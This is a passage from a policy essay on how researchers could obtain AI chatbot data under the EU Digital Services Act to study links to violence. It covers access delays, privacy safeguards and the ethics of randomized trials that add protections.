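Most of these designs depend on data that only the companies hold. Social media researchers have the same problem. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to getting the data they need to study online harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

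The EU has gone further by giving researchers a legal right to request data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and make their results free to the public. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include threats to public security and serious harm to physical or mental well-being. A study of chatbots and violence could plausibly qualify under either.

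The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and of changes to moderation systems, and the results of tests in which a company gave different users different features. If a company had already tested a safety change on a random half of its users, researchers could ask for the results. But Article 40 provides access only to data that a company holds and does not require it to run a new trial. Researchers would also need separate permission to use police or court records.

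On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The new duties apply from January 2027, but it is unclear whether they will cover the conversations most relevant to violence, because the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. They think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question remains unsettled.

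Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT serves the same purpose as a search engine even when it answers without searching the web. According to a figure they cite, it searches the web for 46% of queries. If the law covers only those, researchers could not use it to obtain the other 54%, which would probably include exchanges such as a user's nightly complaints about a neighbour, since these have little need for a web search.

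Access has also been slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the EU's portal opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected the application almost four months later because it failed five of seven criteria. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the organisation AlgorithmWatch has since gained this kind of access and is using it to study Google's AI summaries.

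Even successful applicants depend on the company to tell them what data exists. Researchers have to specify the data they need, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that people who have never had access may not know enough to do so. A company can't refuse simply for commercial reasons, but it can ask for tighter security or object that it doesn't have the data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that researchers and the regulator have little opportunity to check that objection.

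### Privacy and the limits of a trial

Companies also have legitimate reasons to be careful with chat logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes, and often mention others who never agreed to be studied. Removing names would not protect a convicted attacker, because the date and town of the attack could be enough to identify him from newspaper reports.

EU regulators can require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. For a trial, researchers might not need to read any conversations. The company could give a trusted third party a list of who received which system, and the police could give the same third party a list of arrests. The third party could then give the researchers only the totals for each group. A case-control study would intrude more on users' privacy, because a person or a program would have to examine the conversations.

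Asking every user for permission would protect privacy better, but people planning an attack would probably refuse, which would bias the sample. Using the logs without permission avoids that bias but requires a strong legal basis and independent oversight. If users learned that researchers might match their chats to arrest records, some would stop confiding in the chatbot or move to another one, which would affect their privacy and the results.

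An ethical trial should randomize extra protections and never incitement. Both groups should keep every existing safeguard, and one should also receive an additional one, such as a better response to threats or an easier route to a human counsellor. Researchers should never weaken a chatbot's safeguards to see whether more people get hurt, even if the company's terms of service allow experiments.

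Withholding an extra protection from half of the users also needs a justification. Doing so is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the protection works. A stricter refusal, for example, might stop an attack or push an angry user towards a less careful chatbot. Withholding a protection is also easier to defend when the company cannot give it to everyone at once, perhaps because there are too few counsellors. A lottery is then at least as fair as any other way of deciding who gets it first. An independent board should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial early if either group is clearly doing worse.

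Before the trial starts, the company and the researchers would have to agree on what staff will do when a conversation contains a credible threat. Staff should respond the same way in both groups, even if warning the police prevents some of the attacks the trial was meant to count.

A trial that randomizes only protections, such as counselling, provides limited evidence about whether a chatbot is to blame for violence, because a counsellor might calm a man whose anger had nothing to do with what a chatbot wrote.
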